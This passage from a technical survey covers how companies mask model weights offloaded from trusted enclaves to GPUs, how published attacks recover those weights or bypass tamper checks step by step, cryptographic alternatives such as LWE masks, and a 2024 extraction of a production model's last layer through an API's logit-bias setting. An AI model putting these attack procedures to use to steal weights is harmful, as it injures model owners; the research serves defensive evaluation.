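Differential privacy offers a formal way to decide how large a mask needs to be. It limits how much anyone can learn from a noisy release. Suppose W and W′ are two possible values of the secret. The release satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set of possible observations S,

Pr[observation in S, given W] ≤ e^ε × Pr[observation in S, given W′]

A small ε gives strong protection. At ε = 0.1, an observation can be at most 11% more likely under one value than under the other, while at ε = 5 it can be 148 times as likely.

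The usual method draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than a bell curve. Its standard deviation is √2 × Δ/ε, where Δ is the largest possible difference between the two values. To hide a single weight between −3 and +3 times its typical size, Δ would be 6. The noise would then be about 8.5 times as large as a typical weight if ε is 1, and 85 times as large if ε is 0.1. In bfloat16, removing that noise would leave typical errors of 1.4% and 14% of a typical weight, respectively.

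Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) ran into this conflict in *SpliTEE*, where they used differential privacy to hide customers' prompts from a GPU. They had to limit the noise because the errors left after subtraction would otherwise affect the model's answers. They derived an upper limit on the error for each value of ε and chose an ε that kept the error below a safe threshold.

The noise covers the intermediate values calculated from the prompt, not the weights. Adding independent noise to every weight would create a dense mask, which takes too much computation to remove to be useful. A low-rank mask cannot give the same guarantee as independent noise, because its entries depend on one another and a thief can study them together.

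A company that fine-tuned a public checkpoint may not need a very large mask. A thief already knows the public weights, so the secret is the change made by fine-tuning, which was about 3.5% of a column's length in *Game of Arrows*. A mask the same size as the weights would be almost 30 times as large as that change and would leave an error of only 0.2% in bfloat16. Making the mask 100 times larger would damage the model without hiding a low-rank pattern any better, because a thief who identifies the mask's few directions can remove it whatever its size. A higher-rank mask would give more protection but would be slower.

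## Recovery attacks on masked weights

A company has to try removing a mask to find out whether a thief could. A fair test withholds only the keys from the tester, who gets the design of the scheme, the public checkpoint, the masked weights of every layer, and every new copy that the TEE sent to the GPU after changing its keys. The tester builds the most accurate surrogate they can, and the company compares it with the ceiling and the floor.

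Three studies have come close to this standard. In 2025, Wang and colleagues broke schemes that shuffle and scale the columns of a weight matrix, and proposed ArrowCloak to replace them. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. A month later, Zhou and colleagues broke the four common kinds of mask, alone and combined, with a single attack.

### Shuffled and scaled columns

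Scaling and shuffling leave a column's direction unchanged, because direction depends only on the proportions between its entries.

Suppose the public checkpoint contains the column (3.1, 3.9), and fine-tuning changes it to (3, 4). The company multiplies this private column by 10 and moves it to another position in the matrix. The thief sees (30, 40), whose cosine distance from (3.1, 3.9) is 0.0004. Real columns have hundreds of entries, so an unrelated public column is very unlikely to be as close, and the thief can tell which position the private column came from.

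ArrowMatch, the attack from Wang's team, uses this similarity to restore the columns' original order. It then estimates each secret scale factor by comparing the column's length with that of the matching column in the public model. The thief keeps the private column and corrects only its length, so the surrogate retains what the company's fine-tuning added.

On ViT-Base, BERT-Base and GPT2-Base, ArrowMatch returned at least 99.98% of the weight columns to their correct positions. After brief training on a little task data, the columns' lengths were within about 2% of the private ones. The attack worked equally well on models fine-tuned with LoRA.

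Two of the five schemes tested do more than shuffle and scale the weights, but the extra steps added little protection. SOTER keeps 20% of the weights inside the TEE, yet surrogates built from the rest averaged 1.68 times the floor, compared with a ceiling of 1.70. TSQP retrains the model to make its weights less like the public ones, which lowered the average to 1.64. One of TSQP's better results was for GPT2-Base on the MNLI task, where the surrogate scored 73%, between a floor of 43% and a ceiling of 81%. By the formula given earlier, TSQP protected 20% of the gap.

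ArrowCloak did much better against ArrowMatch, an attack designed for older schemes, with surrogates scoring 1.10 times the floor on average. But its protection was weaker in some cases. For BERT-Base on SST-2, the surrogate scored 73.5%, which means the attack recovered about half of the accuracy gap ArrowCloak was supposed to protect, between the floor of 55.3% and the ceiling of 91.9%.

### One mask direction for every column

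ArrowCloak adds a different multiple of the same secret column, v, to every column of a matrix.

ArrowCloak masks a weight column by adding an unknown multiple of a vector v, which changes the column only in the direction of v. A column in one of BERT-Base's square layers has 768 coordinates. If the attacker chooses axes so that one lies along v, the other 767 coordinates are unchanged and, with enough other information, could show which column is which.

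The thief doesn't know v but can estimate its direction from the masked weights. Because v is a sum of many columns, it is usually much longer than any one of them. Adding a different multiple of v to each column therefore spreads the masked columns out along a single line. ArrowRevelio, the attack from Liu's team, finds that line with singular value decomposition, which LoREnc uses to find the strongest part of a matrix. For the three classifiers in the next table, the estimate was within 0.032 degrees of the true direction in every layer.

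After setting that direction aside, ArrowRevelio matches the remaining coordinates to the public checkpoint, much as ArrowMatch does. It then uses the matching public column to estimate how much of v the company added. Across six model-task combinations, it matched 99.92% to 100% of the columns correctly.

| Model and task | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Agreement with victim |
|---|---|---|---|
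| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

ArrowRevelio used no task data and did not query the victim model, so a company couldn't detect it by watching for unusual queries. On BERT-Base, the whole attack took 11.5 seconds on a machine with one GPU.

The other three combinations involved tasks other than classification. A surrogate that outlined polyps in medical images agreed with the victim on 98.35% of its output. The two image generators were harder to reproduce exactly. For one that drew emoji, the surrogate kept the main subject of each picture but changed details such as accessories and background patterns. Liu and colleagues suggest that small errors in the recovered weights build up over the many steps needed to generate an image.

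A smaller mask is harder to find because it stands out less from the weights, but it also rotates the columns less. If the added column is half as long as the original, it can rotate the original by at most 30 degrees, a cosine distance of 0.13. In *Game of Arrows*, the next-closest public column was 0.80 away on average, so ArrowMatch could probably still identify the correct one.

ArrowRevelio depends on the right public checkpoint. When Liu's team attacked a GPT-2 model using a different checkpoint with the same architecture, the attack matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the surrogate scored 51.83%, about the same as guessing. But the company gains little by keeping the checkpoint secret, because a thief can try several to see which fits. The right checkpoint scored 0.80 and the wrong one 0.01 on the team's measure of how clearly the columns matched.

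A company with a private base model is therefore better protected. Wang and colleagues say that even the simpler masks may be adequate when a thief has no related public model.

### What a higher rank costs

A company could hide more of each column by using many mask directions instead of one. Liu's team tested this by masking BERT-Base at four higher ranks and repeating the attack on SST-2. The table shows the results alongside the multiplications needed to remove the mask, as a share of those in the original calculation. The first column of shares applies the 2r/n formula to a 768 × 768 layer. The second gives the team's figure for all 72 protected matrices, which is lower because some of those matrices are larger, and removing a mask of the same rank from a larger matrix takes a smaller share of the multiplications.

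| Rank | Columns matched | Agreement with victim | Removal cost, square layer | Removal cost, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 17% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 33% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 67% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 133% | 100% |

Even at rank 512, the mask leaves 256 of the 768 directions untouched, which is enough to tell the columns apart. The attack also recovered the correct rank in every layer, because the directions containing the mask were much stronger than the rest.

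The surrogate got worse because, in the masked directions, the thief sees only the sum of the private weights and the mask and cannot separate them. ArrowRevelio's formula in effect fills those directions with the public checkpoint's values. At rank 512, the surrogate therefore keeps the company's fine-tuning in only a third of the directions. Someone who only counted matched columns would miss this loss and conclude that the mask had failed completely.

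SST-2 has only two possible answers, so 48% agreement is no better than guessing. At rank 256, the surrogate was still useful. It agreed with the victim on 74.43% of the questions, and the victim was right on 91.63%, so the surrogate must have been right on between 66% and 83%. The other two studies put the floor for BERT-Base on this task at 55% and 58%, so a thief would still gain from the masked weights, even though removing the mask from a square layer at this rank takes two-thirds as much computation as the layer itself.

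At rank 512, removing the mask from a square layer takes a third more computation than the multiplication the company wanted to offload. Running the layer inside the TEE would take less computation, and the thief could not see the weights there. The two options take the same amount of computation at rank 384. Liu and colleagues tested no ranks between 256 and 512, so some rank in that range might protect the model and still save computation, but the saving would be at most a third, before counting the time spent moving data to the GPU and back.

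The same limit applies to wider models because the amount of extra computation, relative to the original multiplication, depends on the mask's rank as a share of the layer's width. Masking two-thirds of the directions in any square layer takes 133% as much computation as the original multiplication. At the width of Llama-3-8B, that would require a mask of about rank 2,731. The earlier estimate was that, at this width, removing a mask of rank higher than about 18 would take longer than running the unprotected model on a GPU.

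The sweep may also overstate how well high-rank masks protect a model, since ArrowRevelio does no training. A thief with some task data could train the surrogate further, or discard it and start from the public checkpoint, and so would reach at least the floor even against a rank-512 mask. A fair test of these masks would repeat the sweep with a short round of training at each rank.

### Four masks at once

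Each kind of mask hides something different. Zhou and colleagues used an attack called Collapse to test whether a combination of masks would hide everything.

They argue that the direction of each private column survives all four kinds of mask. Shuffling and scaling do not affect it. A sparse mask changes so few entries that it barely turns the column. A low-rank mask can turn a column a long way, but only within a few directions, and it leaves the rest of the column unchanged. Using all four together does not fix any of these weaknesses. Since every combination reduces to the single form given earlier, the company also gains nothing by changing the order of the masks or applying some of them twice.

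The team attacked five published schemes and the full combination, each on ten model-task pairs. The table gives the average accuracy of surrogates the team trained directly from the masked weights and of those it built with Collapse. The last column gives the share of the gap between the floor (62.51%) and the ceiling (91.11%) that each mask protected from Collapse.

| Scheme | Kind of mask | Masked weights used directly | Collapse | Protected share |
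|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Sparse | 39.6% | 90.5% | 2% |
| LoRO | Low rank | 41.1% | 90.6% | 2% |
| TSQP | Scaling | 40.5% | 90.5% | 2% |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffling | 41.0% | 90.6% | 2% |
| ArrowCloak | Low rank, scaling and shuffling | 41.0% | 90.3% | 3% |
| All four kinds | Full combination | 39.7% | 90.0% | 4% |

Surrogates trained directly from the masked weights scored far below the floor, but with Collapse, all 60 came within three percentage points of the ceiling. Adding every available mask protected about 4% of the gap instead of 2%, but a difference this small could be due to chance because the team ran each case once.

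Some of the surrogates' accuracy comes from training on a little task data after the attack. To check how much the attack itself recovered, the team compared its intermediate results with the true secrets, using BERT-Base on MNLI with all four masks. Over three runs, the attack returned every column to its correct position, reconstructed the low-rank mask almost perfectly, and found about 99% of the weights that the sparse mask had altered. The surrogates' accuracy therefore comes mainly from the recovered weights.

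These tests covered the core weight transformation in each scheme, but not necessarily every other protection in the original design. They still show that the mask adds very little protection when the thief has the public checkpoint. Customers would nevertheless have to wait for the TEE to remove the mask.

### Changing the keys

Changing the keys in schemes such as LoRO and ArrowCloak can help a thief who keeps the old masked weights, because each change gives the thief another masked version of the same private weights.

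Collapse removes low-rank masks by comparing four copies of the weights, each with a different mask. In the map comparison, this is similar to having one copy with every town moved east or west and another with every town moved north or south. The first gives the correct latitudes and the second the correct longitudes, so together they give each town's true position. Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing the keys more often can make a model easier to steal.

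This also weakens the case for high-rank masks. A rank-512 mask hides two-thirds of the directions in a 768-wide layer, but a fresh random mask would hide a different two-thirds. Three such masks would normally leave no direction hidden in every copy. Neither study tested this, and the thief would still have to combine the copies. The rank sweep used only one copy of the weights, so its results may not hold for a scheme that changes its keys.

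Keeping one mask for the life of the model avoids this problem but brings back the one that changing keys was meant to solve. It also would not have stopped ArrowMatch or ArrowRevelio, which each need only one copy of the masked weights.

Changing the keys can also weaken the protection of a private base model. Collapse uses the public checkpoint only in its last stage. Before that, it lines up the copies and removes the low-rank mask by comparing them with one another. A thief with no public checkpoint could therefore complete these earlier steps, leaving only the sparse changes, the scaling and the original column order secret.

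### Larger models and longer answers

The largest language models in these studies have about 1.5 billion weights, and most of the results come from models with around 100 million. In nearly all the tasks, the model chooses from a fixed list of answers. The studies are therefore more relevant to the bank's loan model, which does similar work, than to a general assistant sold by a company.

Size alone is unlikely to make a model safer. The attacks recover one matrix at a time, and Liu and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, ArrowCloak's mask stands out more as the matrix gets wider. The attack's running time grows with the cube of the width. It took 11.5 seconds on BERT-Base, so a model with the width and number of layers of Llama-3-8B would take very roughly an hour and a half, which is too short to discourage a thief.

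The effect of small recovery errors on long answers is less certain. A classifier makes one decision, and a slight error in the weights usually leaves it unchanged. A chatbot chooses hundreds of tokens, and each choice affects the next, so its surrogate might drift from the victim's wording, as the image generators drifted in their details. But a thief only needs answers of similar quality, not the same wording. The errors are also probably small compared with those from 4-bit rounding, which language models tolerate well. Settling the question would require running the attacks on a larger model and scoring its written answers.

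### Mixing columns together

With every mask above except the low-rank one, each private column reaches the GPU separately, though the company may have moved or scaled it. A scheme could instead mix columns together so that nothing on the GPU matches any individual public column.

GroupCover, published in 2024, mixes columns in large groups. Undoing this takes a matrix multiplication inside the TEE, which with k groups is about 1/k of the original calculation. Wang and colleagues left the scheme out of their tests because they considered that too slow. Zhou and colleagues also point out that it groups similar columns together instead of choosing them at random, so a thief could use the public checkpoint to guess which columns share a group.

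The paired mixing that Zhou's team proposed, called O_ext, is cheaper to undo. If a and b are two private columns, the GPU might receive

a + 3b and 2a + 7b

The GPU multiplies the input by a + 3b and by 2a + 7b, where a and b are two columns of private weights. The TEE then computes the result for a as seven times the first product minus three times the second, and the result for b as the second product minus twice the first. O_ext also mixes the rows in pairs, so each number on the GPU combines four private weights, with sparse and low-rank masks added.

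Against Collapse, O_ext kept surrogates at the floor on average, with individual results ranging from 0.78 to 1.31 times the floor. On the same nine tests, surrogates averaged 90% against whichever older scheme resisted Collapse best. On the team's prototype, O_ext took about 6% longer than the full combination of older masks. It was slightly faster than ArrowCloak, but only because the measured data transfers were shorter. The TEE took 139 milliseconds per block to prepare the data with O_ext and 67 with ArrowCloak.

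Zhou and colleagues did not adapt Collapse to mixed columns, and they do not claim that O_ext is secure in general. Collapse looks for columns that keep their own direction, so it is not surprising that it fails against a scheme that removes them. A better attack would look for the pairs of mixed columns.

ArrowCloak was in the same position in 2025, when surrogates built with ArrowMatch averaged only 10% above the floor. A year later, Collapse built surrogates from ArrowCloak's weights that were almost as accurate as those built from unmasked weights. If a company ships a model with O_ext, a thief can save the masked weights and wait for a better attack.

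## Fresh random masks and cryptographic hardness

A company that wants its weights to stay secret for years would prefer a proof of security to a record of failed attacks. The two main ways to provide one are to hide the secret behind completely random noise and to show that anyone who recovered it could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. Either way, the TEE has to remove the noise quickly and with little memory.

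### One-time pads on activations

Activations are the intermediate values that pass from one layer of a model to the next. To hide an activation x from the GPU, the TEE can add a random vector r, called a one-time pad because the TEE uses it once and then discards it. The GPU multiplies the sum by the weights and returns

(x + r)W = xW + rW

The TEE subtracts rW, which leaves the correct result, xW.

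These schemes hide activations with the pad in order to protect the weights. *SLIP* (2024) splits each weight matrix into two parts. A secure machine holds the more sensitive part, and an ordinary machine holds the rest and does most of the computation. The secure machine pads each activation before sending it out, so that the ordinary machine's owner can't work out the hidden part from a layer's inputs and outputs. *SLIP* claims provable security with no loss of accuracy and little added delay.

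TransLinkGuard uses pads to hide the secret order of its shuffled weights. Partway through each layer, the GPU produces activations in their normal order, and the TEE must shuffle them to match the next weight matrix. If the GPU sent (2, 5, 7) and got back (7, 2, 5), the device owner could read off the secret order. Adding a pad before shuffling changes the numbers, so the owner can no longer match them.

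Pads do not protect the weights already on the GPU. Zhou and colleagues' attack recovered TransLinkGuard's secret order by comparing the shuffled weights with the public checkpoint, without using any activations. A thief might also fill in the hidden part of a SLIP model with the corresponding part of the public checkpoint. Pads are therefore most useful to a company whose base model is private.

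### Rounding into a finite field

Adding a random pad to an ordinary number does not hide the number perfectly. If the pad is between 0 and 100 and the GPU receives 103, the activation must be at least 3. A larger pad reveals less but, like a large mask on the weights, leaves a larger rounding error.

A finite field avoids both problems. The simplest kind contains only the whole numbers from 0 to P − 1, where P is a prime, and results outside that range wrap around, like the hours on a clock. If every value of r is equally likely, every value of x + r is too, whatever x is. The GPU therefore gets no information about x, and because whole-number arithmetic is exact, removing the pad leaves no error.

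For example, suppose P is 11, the activation is 3, the weight is 2 and the pad is 9. The GPU receives 12, which wraps to 1, and returns 2. The TEE calculates the pad's effect, 18, which wraps to 7. It subtracts 7 from 2 to get −5, which wraps to the correct answer, 6. But if the weight were 4, the TEE would get 1 instead of the correct answer, 12, because 12 wraps to 1.

To prevent such mistakes, the field must be larger than any result the model produces. Saini and colleagues use P = 2³¹ − 1, which allows results between about −1.07 billion and +1.07 billion. One matrix in each layer of Llama-3-8B adds up 14,336 products for every output, so in the worst case each product must stay below about 75,000. Weights and activations could then each range from about −270 to +270, which is roughly twice as fine as 8-bit rounding.

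Rounding causes little measured loss of accuracy. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) uses a 31-bit field to hide users' prompts from a server. It rounds the weights and activations to whole numbers, scaled so that no result wraps around, and returns to floating point between multiplications so that the numbers don't keep growing. On WikiText-2, a standard collection of text, rounding changed perplexity by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and by 0.2% for Llama 4, which has 400 billion weights.

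Memory is a bigger overhead. A weight in a 31-bit field takes 4 bytes, compared with 2 in bfloat16, so the matrix with 14,336 inputs grows from 112 to 224 megabytes. The activations passed between the TEE and the GPU also double in size.

### Fresh pads and stored pads

The TEE still has to calculate rW, which takes as much work as xW, just as removing a dense mask from the weights does.

Saini's team measured the delay on a processor with Intel SGX, using a TransLinkGuard-like design that pads one matrix per layer. For Llama-3-8B, calculating a pad's effect took over 70 milliseconds per layer, or more than two seconds per token over 32 layers. For Llama-3.1-405B, it took nearly a second per layer. The team estimates a total of up to 32 seconds per token, but that model has 126 layers, so the total would be closer to two minutes.

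The TEE can avoid this work by preparing K random vectors, n₁ to n_K, when it starts up, and storing them with their effects, n₁W to n_KW. For each activation, it draws random coefficients α₁ to α_K and combines the stored vectors:

r = α₁n₁ + … + α_K n_K

rW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_KW)

The second line needs no multiplication by W. The next table compares the two approaches for Llama-3-8B, with K = 10 for the memory and time per layer of stored pads.

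| | Fresh pads | Stored pads |
|---|---|---|
| TEE memory per layer | 224 MB | 0.7 MB |
| Time to find a pad's effect, per layer | 70 ms | 0.23 ms |
| Wait for the first token, 128-token prompt | 187 s | 3.61 s |
| Output with eight requests at once | 0.5 tokens/s | 18.6 tokens/s |

A third option is to calculate the effects of fresh pads while the device is idle and use each pad only once. Merbaum's team notes that Slalom, an earlier system for protecting prompts, prepares its pads this way. At the speed in the table, eight idle hours would produce enough pads for about 150 prompts of 128 tokens. The pads would take up about 47 gigabytes, and the TEE could encrypt them and keep them in ordinary storage. This might suit a phone app that people use occasionally, but a busy bank would run out of pads.

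### Why stored pads fail

Stored pads are fast but not random enough. The coefficients change each time, but every pad is a combination of the same ten vectors. The noise is therefore confined to a K-dimensional subspace (here K = 10) of the 14,336-dimensional activation space.

Saini's attacker controls what the GPU sends to the TEE and uses this to recover the secret order in four steps.

1. Send the TEE an activation of all zeros. The TEE adds a pad, shuffles the result and returns it, so the attacker sees nothing but shuffled noise.
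2. Repeat this 11 or 12 times. The replies reveal all ten directions that the noise can take after shuffling.
3. Construct a filter that removes anything in those ten directions.
4. Send an activation with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, then filter the reply. The noise disappears, and what remains shows where the TEE moved the 1. Do the same for every other position.

The attacker can then unshuffle the weights. A similar procedure reveals the next layer's order, so the attacker can work through the whole model. Recovering the secrets of one Llama-3-8B layer took about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take just over three hours.

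The team ran the attack on a simulation of a TransLinkGuard-like system with stored pads, so the result does not apply to a version that uses a fresh pad each time. But the attack doesn't need a public checkpoint, so it would defeat shuffling even when the base model is private, a case where Wang and colleagues had suggested that simple masks might be adequate.

Simple fixes don't stop the attack. If the TEE combined a different random selection of stored vectors each time, the noise would stay in the same ten-dimensional space. Keeping K secret would not help either, because an attacker can keep collecting replies until new ones add no new directions. Nor would it help for the TEE to refuse activations of all zeros, because an attacker could send any other activation twice and subtract one reply from the other, which also leaves only shuffled noise.

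Storing more vectors delays the attack only slightly. A TEE with 128 megabytes of memory has room for at most 56 per layer, so the attacker would need about 58 replies instead of 12. To cover every direction, the TEE would have to store 14,336 vectors and their effects. These would take about 4.5 times as much memory as the weight matrix, and combining them would take 4.5 times as many multiplications as calculating rW directly.

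Saini's team used the same weakness to bypass the tamper checks in SOTER and TSQP. These schemes add test inputs with known answers to the GPU's work so that the TEE can detect false results. SOTER makes its tests by combining ten stored inputs. An attacker who collects two batches of messages can find the directions they share and use them to identify the tests. The attacker can then answer the tests correctly and tamper with everything else. This also matters for theft, because the attack on secret orders depends on sending the TEE false values.

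### Learning with Errors

Fresh pads are secure because they are completely random, but that randomness also makes their effects take a lot of work to calculate. The alternative is a mask with hidden structure that looks random to anyone who doesn't know the structure. To prove that such a mask is secure, cryptographers show that breaking it would require solving a problem they believe is hard.

One widely used problem is Learning with Errors (LWE). Someone chooses a secret list of numbers s and a random matrix A, then publishes A and

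b = As + e (mod P)

Here e is a list of small random errors, and "mod P" means that results wrap around at P. The problem is to find s.

Without the errors, recovering the secret is easy. Suppose the secret is (4, 5) and P is 11. The equations 2s₁ + 3s₂ = 1 and s₁ + s₂ = 9 hold after wrapping, and ordinary algebra recovers the secret. If small errors change the right-hand sides to 2 and 8, the same algebra gives (0, 8), which is far from the secret. A computer could still try every possible secret when there are only two unknowns, but not when there are hundreds, and cryptographers know of no efficient way to recover the secret when the errors are suitably chosen.

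The wrapping is as important as the noise. Liu and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, least-squares regression, a standard way to fit a line through noisy data, can efficiently solve a version of the problem without wrapping. Adding small errors to ordinary numbers is therefore not enough to make weights hard to recover.

### Why ArrowCloak's hardness argument fails

When Wang and colleagues introduced ArrowCloak, they argued that removing its mask was an LWE problem. A thief knows the public weights and the masked weights, and wants to find the transformation H that removes the mask. Applying H to the masked weights gives the private weights, so

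public weights = masked weights × H + (public weights − private weights)

This resembles the LWE formula, with the public weights as b, the masked weights as A, H as the secret, and the change made by fine-tuning as the errors.

Liu's team found three faults in this argument. The most basic is that it runs in the wrong direction. To prove that a scheme is as hard to break as LWE is to solve, its designers have to show that a fast method for breaking the scheme would also solve LWE. Wang's team showed only that breaking ArrowCloak can be written in a form that looks like LWE, and many easy problems can be written as special cases of hard ones. For example, finding the shortest tour of three cities is easy, even though it is a case of the travelling salesman problem, which is very hard for thousands of cities.

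The arithmetic is also wrong. LWE uses whole numbers, so Wang's team multiplied each matrix by a large constant and rounded the result. This breaks the equation, because a product of two scaled numbers contains the constant twice. For example, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, but multiplying each number by 1,000 makes the left side 500 × 400 = 200,000 and the right side 200. Wrapping does not correct the mismatch. The argument would need to add a rescaling step and account for the rounding errors that step introduces.

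Finally, LWE requires the entries of A to be uniformly random and the errors to be independent of them, but ArrowCloak's numbers don't follow these distributions. Its masked weights and fine-tuning change both depend on the private weights, and H has a simple structure that an attacker might exploit. Wang's team checked whether the fine-tuning changes on their own had roughly the right distribution, but that does not show that all the parts together form an LWE problem.

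A scheme can have a faulty proof and still be secure, as Liu's team acknowledges, but the practical attack on ArrowCloak's single mask direction showed that ArrowCloak was insecure.

### Masks that look random

LWE can still provide a useful mask if designers build the mask from the problem itself. Let A be an n × r matrix of random numbers, S an r × n matrix of secret numbers, and E an n × n matrix of small errors. The company adds the mask

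R = AS + E (mod P)

to the weights. Each column of R is an LWE problem with its own secret. Under the LWE assumption, R is indistinguishable from a matrix of completely random numbers, so the masked weights W + R are too. A public checkpoint would not help a thief remove the mask, and neither would collecting several copies with fresh masks.

The TEE can remove most of this mask with little computation, because AS is low-rank and computing xAS takes only 2r/n as many multiplications as computing xW. Singular value decomposition, which exposed ArrowCloak's low-rank mask, would not reveal AS, because AS no longer stands out as larger than everything else after the numbers wrap around.

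The errors are harder to remove because E is itself a dense mask, so the simplest choice is to leave its effect, xE, in the result. The customer then gets x(W + E), as if the company had added permanent noise to the weights. If a typical weight is 1,000 after scaling and a typical error is 3, the noise is 0.3% of a typical weight, far below the 11.5% estimated for 4-bit rounding. The company could reduce the noise further and improve accuracy by scaling up the weights, but larger weights need a larger field. LWE gets easier when the field grows but the errors stay the same size, so the company would have to increase r to keep the same security, which adds work in the TEE.

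The value of r depends mainly on the desired level of security, not on the model's width. Common LWE encryption schemes use secrets of roughly 500 to 1,000 numbers. If r were 1,024, removing the mask would take 50% as much computation as the original multiplication at a width of 4,096, 25% at 8,192 and 12.5% at 16,384. Wider models would benefit most, but even 12.5% is too much for a TEE that runs a hundred times slower than a GPU.

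In Learning Parity with Noise (LPN), a related problem, most errors are zero and the rest can be any size. An LPN mask can combine a low-rank part with a sparse part, and the TEE can remove both exactly. Zhou and colleagues' attack removed the same combination from ordinary weights, but the LPN mask uses a finite field and a rank chosen to make the LPN problem hard.

LPN can also produce pads for activations. Maverick, a system from Merbaum and colleagues, makes each pad by combining a few randomly chosen columns of a very large public matrix. It computes the effect of every column in advance, so it can find a pad's effect by combining a few stored results. Unlike ten stored vectors, the columns cover every direction, and under the LPN assumption the pads look random. For a square matrix 16,384 wide, the client took 7.27 milliseconds to pad an activation, check the server's answer and remove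 the pad. Doing the multiplication on the client would have taken 135.12 milliseconds.

Maverick assumes that the weights are public, so it does not protect a private model by itself. A weight-protection scheme could use its pads, but the table of prepared results would be larger than the weight matrix and would have to stay secret. Merbaum's team calls storage a key bottleneck even with public weights. The table might fit in a server TEE with tens of gigabytes of memory, but not in a phone's TEE.

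### What MOSAIC costs

MOSAIC, which Chiang, Zingg and colleagues released in July 2026, comes closest to a cryptographic guarantee for a large language model's weights. According to Merbaum's team, it hides both the customer's inputs and the model from the GPUs that do most of the computation, and its security depends on both LWE and LPN. It also adds Gaussian noise (random values that follow a bell curve) to the calculation. Chiang's team knew about the problem with ArrowCloak's proof and describes a flaw in the proof in an appendix.

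MOSAIC needs a trusted GPU as its TEE, such as an Nvidia card with built-in isolation, rather than a slow central processor. The trusted GPU passes work to untrusted GPUs nearby. Merbaum's team compared MOSAIC with Maverick on Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, using H200 GPUs. MOSAIC used one trusted GPU and three untrusted ones. For each token, the trusted GPU took 43 milliseconds and the untrusted side took 479, or about half a second in total if they take turns. The hospital's most relaxed response target was 200 milliseconds.

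The masked weights took about 290 gigabytes, twice as much as the original 16-bit weights. Two H200s together hold 282 gigabytes, which probably explains why MOSAIC needed a third GPU.

With a single untrusted GPU, Maverick produced tokens 10 to 12 times faster than MOSAIC. Part of the difference is due to MOSAIC hiding the weights, which Maverick does not do. Part is due to the test, since the timings left out the work of preparing Maverick's pads in advance, while MOSAIC generated its masks during each request. Merbaum's team was also testing a competitor to its own system. However, Maverick checks the untrusted GPU's results and MOSAIC does not, so a dishonest owner could return false values to MOSAIC's trusted GPU without being detected.

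Encrypting the whole calculation would remove the need for a trusted GPU, but it is even slower. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) announces a system that runs Llama 3.1 8B on encrypted data at two tokens per second, about the same speed as MOSAIC achieves with a model nine times the size. De Poorter's system protects users' prompts from the company running the model, but it does not protect the weights from a customer.

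A company should also compare MOSAIC with full shielding. Two confidential H200s could hold all of Qwen2.5-72B without masks, so they could replace MOSAIC's four GPUs. When Asad and Grunseid ran the same model in confidential mode on newer Nvidia GPUs, it typically lost about 1% of its speed. MOSAIC therefore makes sense mainly for a company that has many ordinary GPUs but can't get a second trusted one.

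There is little evidence that MOSAIC preserves accuracy. A summary on zkSecurity's news forum repeats the claim that it "matches full-precision BF16 inference on HumanEval", a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. If a model solves 85% of them, the margin of error is about five percentage points. Running both versions on the same problems narrows the margin, but a real loss of two or three points could still go unnoticed.

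Short programs are also an easy test for a system that adds noise to every token. An anonymous commenter on the forum objected that errors might build up over long answers. If the noise changed one token in a thousand, a 100-token program would have about a 10% chance of containing a changed token, and a 2,000-token report about an 86% chance. Many of those changes would be harmless, since a model can often express the same idea in several ways, but a wrong digit in a loan calculation would matter. A more convincing test would measure perplexity on ordinary text, as Merbaum's team did for Maverick's rounding, and check how often the masked and original models choose the same token in long answers.

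## Adding noise to the model's outputs

Even when the weights are hidden, customers can distill the model from the answers they receive. A company can make this copying harder by adding noise to the answers instead of to the weights.

How much a thief learns from each answer depends on what the model returns. A model gives every possible answer a score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose the bank's loan model scores an application 2.1 for "approve", 1.8 for "refer to a manager" and −3 for "decline", which gives probabilities of about 57%, 42% and 0.3%. A thief who sees only the decision learns that the loan was approved, while one who sees the logits also learns that the application nearly went to a manager and was never likely to be declined. Small random changes to the logits make this extra information less accurate and usually don't change the decision. Larger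 changes also alter some decisions.

### Stealing the last layer through an API

Exact scores can reveal a model's weights as well as its behaviour. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted the last layer of two OpenAI models through the company's public API (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

The last layer turns a short list of internal values into one logit for every token in the model's vocabulary. In LLaMA 7B, it turns 4,096 values into 32,000 logits, which can therefore vary in only 4,096 independent directions. After about 4,096 different prompts, each new list of logits is a linear combination of earlier ones. Applying singular value decomposition to the collected logits gives the number of independent directions, which is the model's width. It also gives the layer's weights, except for an unknown linear mixing of the columns.

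OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias setting let users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini's team raised four tokens at a time into the top five and compared each with a fixed reference token, until they had covered every token in the vocabulary.

Extracting the last layer cost $4 for the ada model and $12 for the larger babbage. The team estimated a cost of $2,000 to $8,000 for two versions of GPT-3.5 but did not extract their weights. The last layer holds only about 2% of the weights in a model like LLaMA 7B, and the method does not work on earlier layers. A company that fine-tuned a public checkpoint would lose very little, because the thief can download almost the same layer.

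To test noise as a defence, the team added random values to the logits of GPT-2, ada and babbage and extracted the layer again. More noise made the extracted layer less accurate. They did not measure how much the same noise would have made the outputs less useful, so the experiment covers only the security side of the trade-off. Rounding the weights of LLaMA 7B to 4 bits did not add enough noise to hide the model's width.

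The team's web summary, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), reports that Google and OpenAI instead limited API queries that combine logit bias with log probabilities, and that OpenAI did so on 3 March 2024. As a result, logit bias still influenced which tokens the model chose but no longer changed the log probabilities it returned, according to a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*. OpenAI's help pages still describe logit bias as an available setting.

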